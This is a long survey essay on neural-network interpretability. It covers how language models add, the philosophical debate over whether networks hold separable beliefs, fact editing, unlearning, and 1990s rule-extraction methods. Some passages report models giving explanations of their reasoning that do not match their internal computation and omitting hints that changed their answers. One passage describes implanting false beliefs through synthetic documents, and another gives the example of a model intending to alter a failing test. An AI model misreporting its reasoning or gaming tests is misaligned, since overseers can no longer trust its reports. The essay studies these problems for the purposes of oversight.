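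Whether researchers see an exact rule can also depend on how they label the inputs. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier researchers who trained transformers on modular multiplication had found no clear pattern of a few frequencies. But multiplication becomes addition if each number is replaced by a suitable exponent. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Points on a circle that look disordered when labeled with ordinary numbers may be regular when labeled with exponents. An apparent lack of rules may therefore mean only that the investigator has used the wrong concepts, which is a reason not to infer Smolensky's hypothesis from a failed analysis.

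### How language models add

A language model learns arithmetic along with everything else in its training text, and the method it learns is messier. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that Llama 3 8B and similar models use a "bag of heuristics". Single neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain remainder, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit. No single neuron computes the sum, but their combined effect usually makes the right answer the most probable. Removing the neurons for one heuristic mainly reduced accuracy on the sums to which it applied.

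Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, however, reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that several models of this size place numbers on a helix and add them with a method similar to Nanda's clock. The two accounts may overlap, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number could fit either.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced individual sums through a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt lead to the answer. They started with the replacement model from *Circuit Tracing*, in which features and error terms replace each layer's small network, and kept the attention weights fixed at their original values for that prompt.

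The influences on each feature then add up exactly. Suppose a feature receives 0.6 from one earlier feature, 0.3 from another and 0.1 from an error term. Its total input is 1.0, and a tenth of that is unexplained. The researchers then delete the features that contribute little to the answer, group similar ones together, and check the resulting explanation by changing features in the original model. Because the attention weights stay fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An attribution graph is thus incomplete in Smolensky's sense, but it marks where the gaps are.

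For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for a sum of about 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two and outputs 95.

Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The last-digit path works like a memorised addition table and is exact, while the other path estimates the sum and only has to be close enough. If the model simply gave the number ending in 5 that is nearest to its estimate, any estimate from 91 to 99 would give 95, and an estimate of 88 would give 85. The real combination is more complicated, but it should produce the same kind of mistake, an answer that is wrong by ten. The rule of addition therefore describes this circuit the way Ohm's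 law described Smolensky's network. The circuit's answers match the rule as long as the estimate stays within its margin.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature acting as the table entry for 6 and 9 was also active when the model predicted the year of a journal volume, which involved adding the volume number to a date. The feature is therefore a reusable part of the kind classical theorists asked for, although it belongs to a method that no textbook teaches.

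### What Claude said it had done

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph contains no sign of it.

Smolensky's account of the mind allows for such a mismatch. He separated an "intuitive processor", which handles perception, fluent speech and most skilled action, from a "conscious rule interpreter", which follows instructions expressed in words. He thought a network could have both. Once it had mastered language, it could store a rule as a pattern of activity, then retrieve and follow the rule when its condition applied. It would have to work through rules one at a time, but it could learn a new one quickly. With practice, direct connections from problem to answer would take effect before the network had retrieved the first rule.

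A language model that writes out a long sum step by step does something quite like this, since it produces each line with the earlier lines in view. A model that answers at once relies on the intuitive part alone. Models can also do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down, and Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Claude's order of learning differs from that of Smolensky's novice, who first follows the rule and then outgrows it. Claude learned to add and to explain addition from the same mass of text, and nothing in training required the two to match. Its explanation is a model of addition built from outside, which is roughly what Minsky took human introspection to be.

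Pinker and Prince disagreed with how Smolensky separated exact rule-following from intuitive processing. Nobody teaches children the sound rules behind "ripped" and "patted", and speakers cannot state them, yet they apply them without exception. Only when people reflect on language or joke about it do they behave like the past-tense network and extend patterns by resemblance, as in "VAXen" for several VAX computers. If that is right, intuitive processing can also follow exact rules, and what speakers can put into words is a poor guide to which processes follow them.

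Later experiments suggest that models have some access to their own processing, but not enough to make their reports about it reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions and looked for cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey tested whether a model could name a concept he had planted, which is much easier than describing a method of calculation. He added the concept's direction to the model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms when he had added nothing. The concept did not appear in the text, so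 the model could not have guessed it by reading the conversation.

Training can improve such reports. Belinda Li and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), trained models on what interpretability tools had already found in them, such as what a feature responds to. The models could then answer new questions of the same kind, and a model generally explained itself better than another model did, even a more capable one. Because the training answers came from the tools, errors in the tools carry over into the reports. By November 2026, Barez and colleagues listed models' self-interpretation among six main approaches in the field and included procedures for validating what the models report.

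### When the rule is exact

The networks known to compute a rule exactly are mostly small and trained on a single task. Nanda's transformer first memorised its training examples, which were 30% of all possible sums. It switched to the general, circular method only after much further training under a penalty on large weights, which favoured that method because it fitted the examples with smaller weights than memorising did. In a language model, addition has to share weights with everything else the model has learned, and combining a rough estimate with a digit table already gets most short sums right. Training therefore probably puts little pressure on the model to develop an exact method.

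The number of steps available also seems to matter. Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez trained a one-layer transformer only on ordinary addition, and it learned to work digit by digit, much like the schoolbook method. It failed on rare sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry in the last column causes a chain of further carries. Quirke and colleagues later trained deeper networks and could find no such failures in them. A language model that answers immediately must pass carries along within a fixed number of layers, but if it writes out its working, it can take as many steps as the sum requires.

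This explanation rests on comparisons between networks that differ in many ways at once. Nobody has trained a large language model twice, changing only the pressure towards exact addition. Under this explanation, Smolensky's hypothesis remains a generalisation with known exceptions. He was describing intuitive processing of the kind that language requires, and his word "generally" has held up well there. A rule found in a large model should come with an estimate of how often it fails and on which inputs, which engineers who extracted rules from networks in the 1990s had already begun to measure.

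## Whether a single belief can be located in a network

A rule describes what a network does over many inputs, but people usually explain each other's actions by citing single beliefs. For example, someone might say that Henry opened the refrigerator because he believed his car keys were in it. Three philosophers argued in 1990 that if minds are networks of a certain kind, explanations like this one are false, because such a network contains nothing that could be Henry's belief.

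### The argument from shared storage

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1990) thought that ordinary psychology assumes beliefs have meanings, help to cause other beliefs and behaviour, and are separate from one another. They called this "propositional modularity". Because beliefs are separate, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only where his keys are. A belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose Inspector Clouseau knows that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train has stopped running. Either fact would show that the butler is lying when he says he spent the evening at the hotel and took the morning train back. Common sense holds that Clouseau may have reasoned from either belief or both, and that there is normally a fact about which he used.

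The argument runs as follows.

1. Ordinary psychology is committed to propositional modularity.
2. In some networks every weight helps to store many propositions, and every proposition is spread over many weights, so no separate part stands for any one of them.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition or another produced a given output.
4. If networks of this kind are the best account of human memory, nothing in the mind fits the ordinary description of a belief. Beliefs then do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, does not exist.

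Philosophers call this conclusion eliminativism. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued only that it follows if minds are such networks, without arguing that they are. They excluded networks that merely serve as hardware for a symbolic program.

### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

To illustrate the second premise, they trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs".

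In a semantic network, a symbolic model of memory in which each proposition has its own node, anyone could point to the node added for the new proposition. But the differences between Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and none corresponded to that proposition. Ramsey, Stich and Garon also concluded that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, yet have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe. "Believes that dogs have fur" would then be useless for stating psychological laws.

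The comparison is weaker than it looks. Networks trained on identical data can end up with completely different weights, as NETtalk did, so differences all over Networks A and B do not show what learning one more proposition does. The input codes are also a problem. Each proposition consists of eight digits for the animal and eight for the property, and the property codes follow a pattern:

| Property | Code | Number of 1s | True of |
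|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 00001111 | 4 | Dogs, cats |
| Paws | 00110011 | 4 | Dogs, cats |
| Fleas | 00111111 | 6 | Dogs, cats |
| Legs | 00111100 | 4 | Dogs, cats |
| Scales | 00110000 | 2 | Fish |
| Fins | 00001100 | 2 | Fish |
| Gills | 00000011 | 2 | Fish |
| Eggs (added for Network B) | 11001000 | 3 | Fish |

A proposition is true when either the animal is a fish or the property's code has at least four 1s, but not both. This rule is an exclusive or, which two hidden units can compute. It fits all seventeen propositions, so a network that had learned it from the first sixteen would already have judged "Fish have eggs" to be true. It also gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which Network A got right without having seen them in training.

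Backpropagation may not have found this rule, since many other solutions are possible with four hidden units. Even so, the example shows that a network can lack separate beliefs without being opaque. A hand-made network that used the rule would be completely readable, yet no part of it would stand for "Dogs have fur".

### Patterns, dispositions and causes

Several critics thought that Ramsey, Stich and Garon should have looked for beliefs in the network's activations instead of its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take on the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12, and that pattern could be the belief. Ramsey, Stich and Garon replied that beliefs last, whereas an activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. They added that a network has only one activation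 pattern at a time.

Other critics proposed that a lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern, as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry. The reply was that all these dispositions depend on the same weights, so nobody could say that Clouseau's disposition concerning the train was active while the one concerning the hotel was inactive.

Transformers weaken the first answer because they keep a vector for every earlier position in the text, so they hold many patterns at once. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related objection, that feed-forward networks like A and B are too weak to have even a short-term memory.) But these vectors disappear when the conversation ends, and anything the model stores permanently is still in its weights.

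The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that the mind's internal workings might look nothing like a list of sentences. In *Dealing in Futures*, he argued that if a region of a network's activation space were devoted to representing that a mouse is eating sesame seeds, the network would contain something corresponding to that belief. He did not expect brains to be organized so neatly, and thought a belief was more likely to be a fact about the skills of a whole system of many networks, none of which represents the belief by itself. In *Beyond Eliminativism*, he added that a good high-level description can group together mechanisms that are physically quite different.

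He also proposed a test for which beliefs cause an action that does not require locating them. A belief caused the action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur, but not without the belief that there had been a crash. Stich replied in *Do True Believers Exist?* with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so the test wrongly implies that his belief about the train did not cause his conclusion.

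Interpretability researchers have met the same difficulty. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer of a language model and found that a later layer often compensated. Deleting a component can therefore make it look less important than it was. Researchers can avoid this by holding the later components at the values they had in the normal run while removing the earlier one. For Clouseau, that would mean removing the train belief while keeping the hotel belief as inactive as it actually was. So Stich's objection defeats Clark's simple test, but not every counterfactual test.

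Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that the third premise follows from the second only if a representation has to be a separate part to be a cause, and could find no argument for that requirement. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the disease, although the chemical structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. Beliefs could likewise be separate causes in psychology without being separate parts of a network.

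Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel tried to answer the argument by building a very simple distributed network in which, as Egan reports, they could add or delete a single representation. Ramsey replied that no feature of their model both acted separately and was truly distributed. He was more willing to concede that networks which share a belief may have something in common. NETtalk supports that concession, since it reached similar groupings from different starting weights.

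Stich later lost confidence in the conclusion for a different reason. Even if common sense is wrong about many features of beliefs, concluding that beliefs do not exist requires a theory of reference, and Stich came to think that no theory of reference was correct for such cases. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, also admitted that philosophers on both sides, himself included, had been guessing, without empirical evidence, what ordinary people take beliefs to be.

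### Finding a fact in a language model

The 1990 paper conta‌ined a test that does not depend on what ordinary people think. A word processor may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the system could erase that sentence without changing the others. Ramsey, Stich and Garon conceded that finding a hidden encoding of this kind in a network like theirs would seriously undermine their argument.

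Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried something very similar in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method for finding a fact, causal tracing, uses three runs of the model. In the first, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every internal state. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal state to its value from the first run. The more this raises the probability of "Seattle", the more that state matters to the prediction.

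In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of the effect at that token came from the small networks inside the middle layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that these networks retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

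### A rank-one edit

They then tried to rewrite such a fact. They treated one weight matrix *W* in a middle layer as a memory that receives a key *k*, a vector for the subject, and returns a value *Wk*, which carries information about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, they first searched for a value *v* that would make the model say "Rome". Their method, called ROME, then changes the matrix to

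*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*u*ᵀ, where *u* = *C*⁻¹*k* / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*).

*C* records which keys are common in ordinary text. The added matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of one vector, *u*. Because *u*ᵀ*k* = 1, the new matrix returns exactly *v* for the Eiffel Tower. For any other key *k*₂, the output shifts by *u*ᵀ*k*₂ times the shift for the Eiffel Tower.

Suppose keys have only two numbers, and the Eiffel Tower's is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8). If *u* were (1, 0), the Louvre would receive 60% of the change and move most of the way to Rome. If the Louvre is very common in the sample text, *C* turns *u* to roughly (1, −0.75). The Louvre's share is then 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while the Eiffel Tower's is still 1. But if Notre-Dame's key is (0.8, 0.6), it receives 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 of the change. With two dimensions, the edit can leave only one other direction unchanged.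 Real keys have thousands of dimensions, but a model stores far more facts than that, in superposition.

On a test set of invented facts, edited versions of GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 96% of reworded prompts. For related subjects that should not have changed, the models gave the right answer the higher probability 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. By the standard of 1990, this was a partial success. No part of the network stored only the edited fact, but a small, calculated change to shared weights altered it and left most related facts unchanged.

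In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the edit worked because causal tracing had found where the fact was stored. They edited facts at different layers of another model, GPT-J. The choice of layer greatly affected success, but the tracing result for a particular fact barely predicted which layer would work best for it. Editing often worked well at layers where tracing had found little.

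Tracing shows which states carry the information in a damaged run, whereas an edit only has to insert a strong enough answer where later layers will use it. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the old fact was stored where the researchers made the edit, and the old fact may still be in the network.

### Side effects and implied facts

Editing did worse in later tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues asked edited models ordinary questions and let them write their own answers. Earlier tests had usually given the model the correct words up to that point at each step, which revealed part of the answer and its length. Without this help, average success was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. When the researchers made edits one after another in the same model, the methods failed drastically after only 1,000 edits.

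*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea behind *C*. It reduces the damage by allowing changes only in directions that barely appear in the keys of a large sample of other knowledge, so it can protect only what that sample represents.

An edit can also change too little. Roi Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that adding the fact "Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son" to a model should also change its answer about Jack's siblings. The editing methods they tested often failed to make such changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

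This complicates the idea of propositional modularity. Egan had observed that if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he cannot be reached by phone, so people hardly ever gain or lose exactly one belief. An edit that changed one sentence and nothing else would be more isolated than changes in human belief usually are, and more like teaching someone to recite a line.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested ways of implanting false facts in a model. They counted a false fact as deeply believed if the model used it in reasoning several steps away, kept to it under challenge, and represented it internally much as it represents facts learned in the normal way. Direct edits to the weights did badly by this standard. Training the model on many artificial documents that took the false fact for granted often succeeded, but facts that contradicted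 basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from real knowledge. It seems that a fact becomes a belief largely through its connections to everything else the model knows, and that changing the weights at one point does not supply those connections.

### Erasing knowledge

A model may still have a fact after it stops giving it as an answer. This complicates deletion as a test of whether a fact is stored separately, though it ought to be the most direct one. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tried several methods of removing a set of facts from a model, then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on the rest. The facts were independent, so learning some should not have helped the model guess the others, yet it recovered 88% of its original accuracy on them. The methods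 had mostly suppressed the answers, and a little retraining on some of the facts brought back the others too.

The more durable approaches act before or during the original training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The result shows little about how a network stores a fact, because the models never learned the filtered material.

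*Beyond Data Filtering*, by Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues (December 2025), is more relevant to the old dispute. The researchers reserved some of a small model's weights for one subject, such as biology, and let text on that subject change only those weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Relearning the subject then took seven times as many steps as after a standard removal method. Networks can evidently keep some knowledge separate if trained to. But the researchers isolated a whole subject, and nobody has shown that a large model could keep each of its facts separate in this way.

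The second of the four steps in the 1990 argument has held up best. Storage in an ordinary network is shared, and no known method can remove any chosen fact and leave everything else unchanged. But sharing is a matter of degree, and edits show that some facts can be partly isolated. The third step fails because researchers can often determine whether a particular internal state produced a particular answer, even when that state has no units of its own. Without the third step, shared storage gives no reason to deny that a network, or a person, has beliefs.

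### A log of beliefs and desires

Editing starts with a fact the researcher has already chosen. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposed the more ambitious aim of interpreting AI systems through their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. His central challenge is to build a tool for "thought logging", which would record a system's relevant beliefs, desires, intentions and degrees of confidence over time. Such a log might show that a model believes a test will fail, wants it to pass and intends to alter it. A list of features alone would not distinguish what the model believed from what it wanted.

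Chalmers reviewed the existing methods and found that each falls short. Causal tracing and probes require the researcher to pick a proposition in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not, but the features they find mostly resemble concepts rather than whole propositions. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, but it may not reflect what the model is doing.

To write an entry, the tool also needs a theory of what makes an internal state mean one thing and not another, and philosophers have not agreed on one. A model can represent the proposition that the user is a doctor because it believes the proposition, doubts it or is writing a story in which it is true, and the tool has to tell these attitudes apart. The log also has to be selective, because any system that believes a few things believes endlessly many of their obvious consequences.

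Under Chalmers's proposal, beliefs may be spread across the weights, but a useful log still has to show which ones the system is using on a given occasion, so the question about Clouseau needs an answer. The propositional probes that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built in 2024 are a small step towards such a log, but they do not show whether the model believes a statement or has merely read it.

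## Turning a trained network into if-then rules

Engineers tried to express everything a network had learned in if-then rules like MYCIN's long before Chalmers proposed a log of a system's beliefs. They succeeded for some small networks and measured how closely the rules matched the networks.

### Why engineers wanted rules

By the early 1990s, networks were often more accurate than programs that learned rules directly from examples, but people could not check how the networks reached their answers. This mattered to doctors and to anyone running expensive machinery. In 1988, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published one of the first methods for extracting rules, for a network that made medical diagnoses. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their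 answers.

Scientists had another reason to extract rules, which was that a network might have discovered something in the data. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares a trained network to Pierre de Fermat, who announced a wonderful discovery about his last theorem without telling anyone what it was.

Andrews and colleagues proposed criteria for comparing extraction methods. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, defines these criteria. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network, whether or not it is correct. Rules are consistent if retraining the network and extracting rules again produces the same predictions. Comprehensibility is how easily people can understand the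 rules, which researchers usually estimate by counting the rules and their conditions.

The methods also differ in whether they examine the network's individual units. A "decompositional" method extracts rules for each hidden and output unit and then combines them. A "pedagogical" method treats the network as a black box and describes only how its outputs depend on its inputs.

Accuracy and fidelity are easy to confuse. Suppose a network diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly. Rules that diagnosed all 100 correctly would agree with the network on exactly those 90, so their fidelity would be 90% even if their author had never seen the network. A fidelity score means much more when it is higher than the network's accuracy, because the rules must then reproduce some of the network's mistakes.

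### Searching the weights of one unit

The method of Saito and Nakano, which LiMin Fu also developed, looks for sets of inputs that are enough to switch a unit on. Towell and Shavlik call this kind of method subset search. It assumes that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so that each connection passes on either its whole weight or nothing. A rule is then a set of inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold. (Inputs with negative weights become "not" conditions.)

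For example, a unit might have seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Inputs A, B and C have weights of 6.2, 6.1 and 6.0. Inputs D, E, F and G have weights of 1.2, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.0.

| Inputs that are on | Total | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| D, E, F, G | 4.4 | Off |
| A, D, E, F, G | 10.6 | Off |
| B, C | 12.1 | On |

The second row gives the highest total possible with only one of A, B and C, and the third gives the lowest possible with two. The unit therefore computes "at least two of A, B and C", and the other four inputs never change its output.

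A subset search has to find this by trial. Seven inputs form 2⁷ = 128 sets, of which 64 exceed the threshold. Most of these are redundant, since "A and B and D" adds nothing to "A and B". Three rules remain: "A and B", "A and C", and "B and C". With 30 inputs there would be more than a billion sets.

Even a completed search can produce a description too long to be useful. A unit that turns on when at least five of its ten inputs are on needs 252 plain if-then rules, one for each way of choosing five inputs from ten, and a reader would have trouble seeing that together they just count inputs. To limit the search, Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule, which is too few to express even one of those 252. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

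### Rules that count

Towell and Shavlik's own method searches directly for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions are true". On the unit above, it works as follows.

1. Group connections with similar weights. A, B and C form one group, and D, E, F and G form another.
2. Give every connection its group's average weight, which is 6.1 for the first group and 1.1 for the second.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect the outcome. One large weight and all four small ones total 10.5, which is still below the threshold, so the second group goes. The method also removes any group that never matters for a training example.
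4. Retrain the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, in case the earlier steps have changed when units switch on.
5. Write out what is left. The unit is on if 6.1 times the number of active inputs among A, B and C is more than 10.9.
6. Simplify this to "at least two of A, B and C".

Some units keep two or more groups, and their rules are less tidy. If rewriting a rule without weights would take more than five simpler rules, the program keeps the weighted sum.

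The method was designed for networks that begin as rules. Towell and Shavlik's program KBANN turns a set of textbook rules into a network with a unit for each conclusion. Ordinary training then corrects the weights. The extracted rules can reuse the textbook's names for the units if training has not changed what the units stand for.

Towell and Shavlik tested this on two problems in genetics. One was to identify promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, among 106 sequences, half of which were promoters. The textbook rules were so strict that they matched none of the promoters. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the superfluous DNA that cells remove when making proteins, in 1,000 sequences.

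Towell and Shavlik extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections. One rule requires any three of five particular letters in fixed positions, whereas the textbook rule required every letter to match. The network had also learned to ignore a group of textbook rules about the twist of the DNA helix. A program that directly revised the rules also dropped that group, and Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist mattered less than biologists had thought.

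They were less good as a description of the network.

| Problem | Method | Same answer as the network | Same answer when the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | Subset search | 87% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | Subset search | 86% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 31% |

These figures are for the training examples. Subset search produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, and was still less faithful overall than the M-of-N method.

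When the promoter network was wrong, the M-of-N rules disagreed with it nine times out of ten, and because there are only two possible answers, the rules were right in those cases. Extraction had removed many small weights that fitted chance patterns in the training data, and Towell and Shavlik think this is also why the splice-junction rules did better on new examples than the networks they came from. The added accuracy is useful to a biologist, but an engineer who wanted to know where the network would fail would have learned very little from the rules, despite their fidelity of 99%.

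Artificial problems gave a cleaner test of whether the method finds the right rule, because that rule is known. One was "exactly two of six conditions are true", which takes 15 plain rules with six conditions each, or the single rule "at least two, but not at least three". Towell and Shavlik started networks from 15 faulty versions of the rule. Seven of these networks never learned even their training examples, so a bad starting theory could be worse than none. The M-of-N method extracted exactly the right rule whenever it learned the problem from the other networks.

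### Proving that a rule holds

Methods that extract rules unit by unit work poorly when hidden units do not represent clear logical conditions. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, avoided this problem by testing rules about the network as a whole, using a method that can prove a rule true for every input the rule covers.

The method gives each unit an interval that its activation must lie in. To test a rule such as "if the inputs are in these ranges, the answer is yes", it assumes that the answer is no and checks whether any set of activations fits. It narrows the intervals by working forwards and backwards through the layers, using linear programming (a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that linear limits allow). If an interval becomes empty, no set of activations fits, so the rule has no exceptions.

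Suppose a single unit outputs yes when 4*x* + 2*y* − 4 is above zero, and the proposed rule is that it outputs yes if *x* is at least 0.8 and *y* is at least 0.6.

1. Assume that the answer is no, so 4*x* + 2*y* is at most 4.
2. Because *x* is at least 0.8, 4*x* is at least 3.2, which leaves at most 0.8 for 2*y*.
3. Then *y* is at most 0.4. But the rule applies only if *y* is at least 0.6, so no exception exists.

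The method can now try to generalize the rule. The rule still holds if *x* only has to be at least 0.75, but not if the limit is 0.65, because at *x* = 0.65 and *y* = 0.6 the total is −0.2. Thrun's program started from single examples and widened the ranges in this way as long as it could prove the result.

He applied it to a network that had learned, from 8,192 examples, where the tip of a robot arm ends up for given joint angles. The rules had to identify which positions were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. One of them states that the arm is safe whenever its second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and its third at 27.3 degrees or less. This covers 17.1% of all possible positions. Later rules covered much less:

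| Number of rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, and each rule describes a box with straight sides, so no finite number of rules would cover every position. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm separates three questions about a set of rules: whether they are true of the network, whether they contradict each other, and whether they determine the output for every input. Thrun's rules are all true of the network and so cannot contradict each other, but they leave the output undetermined for nearly a sixth of the positions.

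The network had only five hidden units, and about 50 weights and thresholds. Ten thousand rules are a much longer description than the network itself. Thrun doubted that a compact and accurate set of rules would exist for every network, and suggested that "neural networks are their own best description". For the robot arm, though, someone may not need a complete description. A few rules that are certain to be correct can mark out a region where the network's answer is reliably "safe", and the engineer can keep the arm inside it. (The proof concerns the network, so the arm is safe there only if the network has learned the geometry properly.)

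### Growing a tree from queries

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, a program that queries a trained network and uses its outputs to build a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a classification. TREPAN does not rely on proofs or examine the network's internals.

TREPAN first replaces the label of every training example with the network's answer. It then picks the question that best separates the network's yes answers from its no answers, and repeats this on each branch. A question can be a count, such as "are at least two of these three conditions true?" Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of examples on the lower branches, but TREPAN can generate new cases that fit the branch and run them through the network to get its answers. It uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

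It extends the tree where this could improve fidelity most, using the score

*f* = (share of cases that reach the branch) × (1 − fidelity on those cases).

If 40% of cases reach a branch where the tree matches the network 90% of the time, that branch scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that 10% of cases reach, where the tree matches the network 50% of the time, scores 0.05, so TREPAN splits it first. TREPAN stops when, within each branch, the network almost certainly gives every case the same answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 questions.

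| Task | Accuracy of network | Accuracy of tree | Fidelity of tree | Questions in tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |

These are averages over several networks, tested on examples not used to train the networks or build the trees. The trees were more accurate, and often much smaller, than those that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data. For protein-coding DNA, C4.5 needed 155 questions.

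The fidelity scores all look high, but they mean different things. For heart disease, fidelity is 9.6 points above the network's accuracy. The network was wrong in 15.5% of cases, so the tree must have shared at least three in five of its mistakes. In the two DNA tasks, fidelity is lower than the network's accuracy, so a perfect classifier built without any knowledge of the network would have matched its outputs better than the tree did. Those trees may still be good summaries, but their scores don't show that they captured anything peculiar to the network.

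TREPAN's made-up cases are another weak point. The method draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, so it can query the network about a patient whose combination of age, symptoms and test results would never occur. Some of the tree's few questions may then only help sort such patients.

### Why extraction stalled

Extraction methods multiplied in the 1990s and then declined. El Mekkaoui and colleagues found that most of them suit only shallow networks, and suggested that fading interest in neural networks may explain the decline. But the methods themselves also had problems, which got worse as networks grew larger.

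The M-of-N method depends on units that already have names. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that if a network lacks a concept it needs, training will stretch the meaning of an existing unit to cover it. The extracted rule then uses the old name for a new meaning, which could be worse than having no name. In a network that starts from random weights, the rules for later layers would contain conditions like "hidden unit 4 and not hidden unit 9", and the reader would still have to find out what those units mean.

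Computing time was easier to reduce, if researchers were willing to restrict the rules. The M-of-N method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections to a unit, whereas a subset search's grows exponentially. Alexander and Mozer fitted a unit's weights to templates for particular kinds of rule. This made simple "and" and "or" rules quick to find, but a unit might not compute a rule of the chosen kind.

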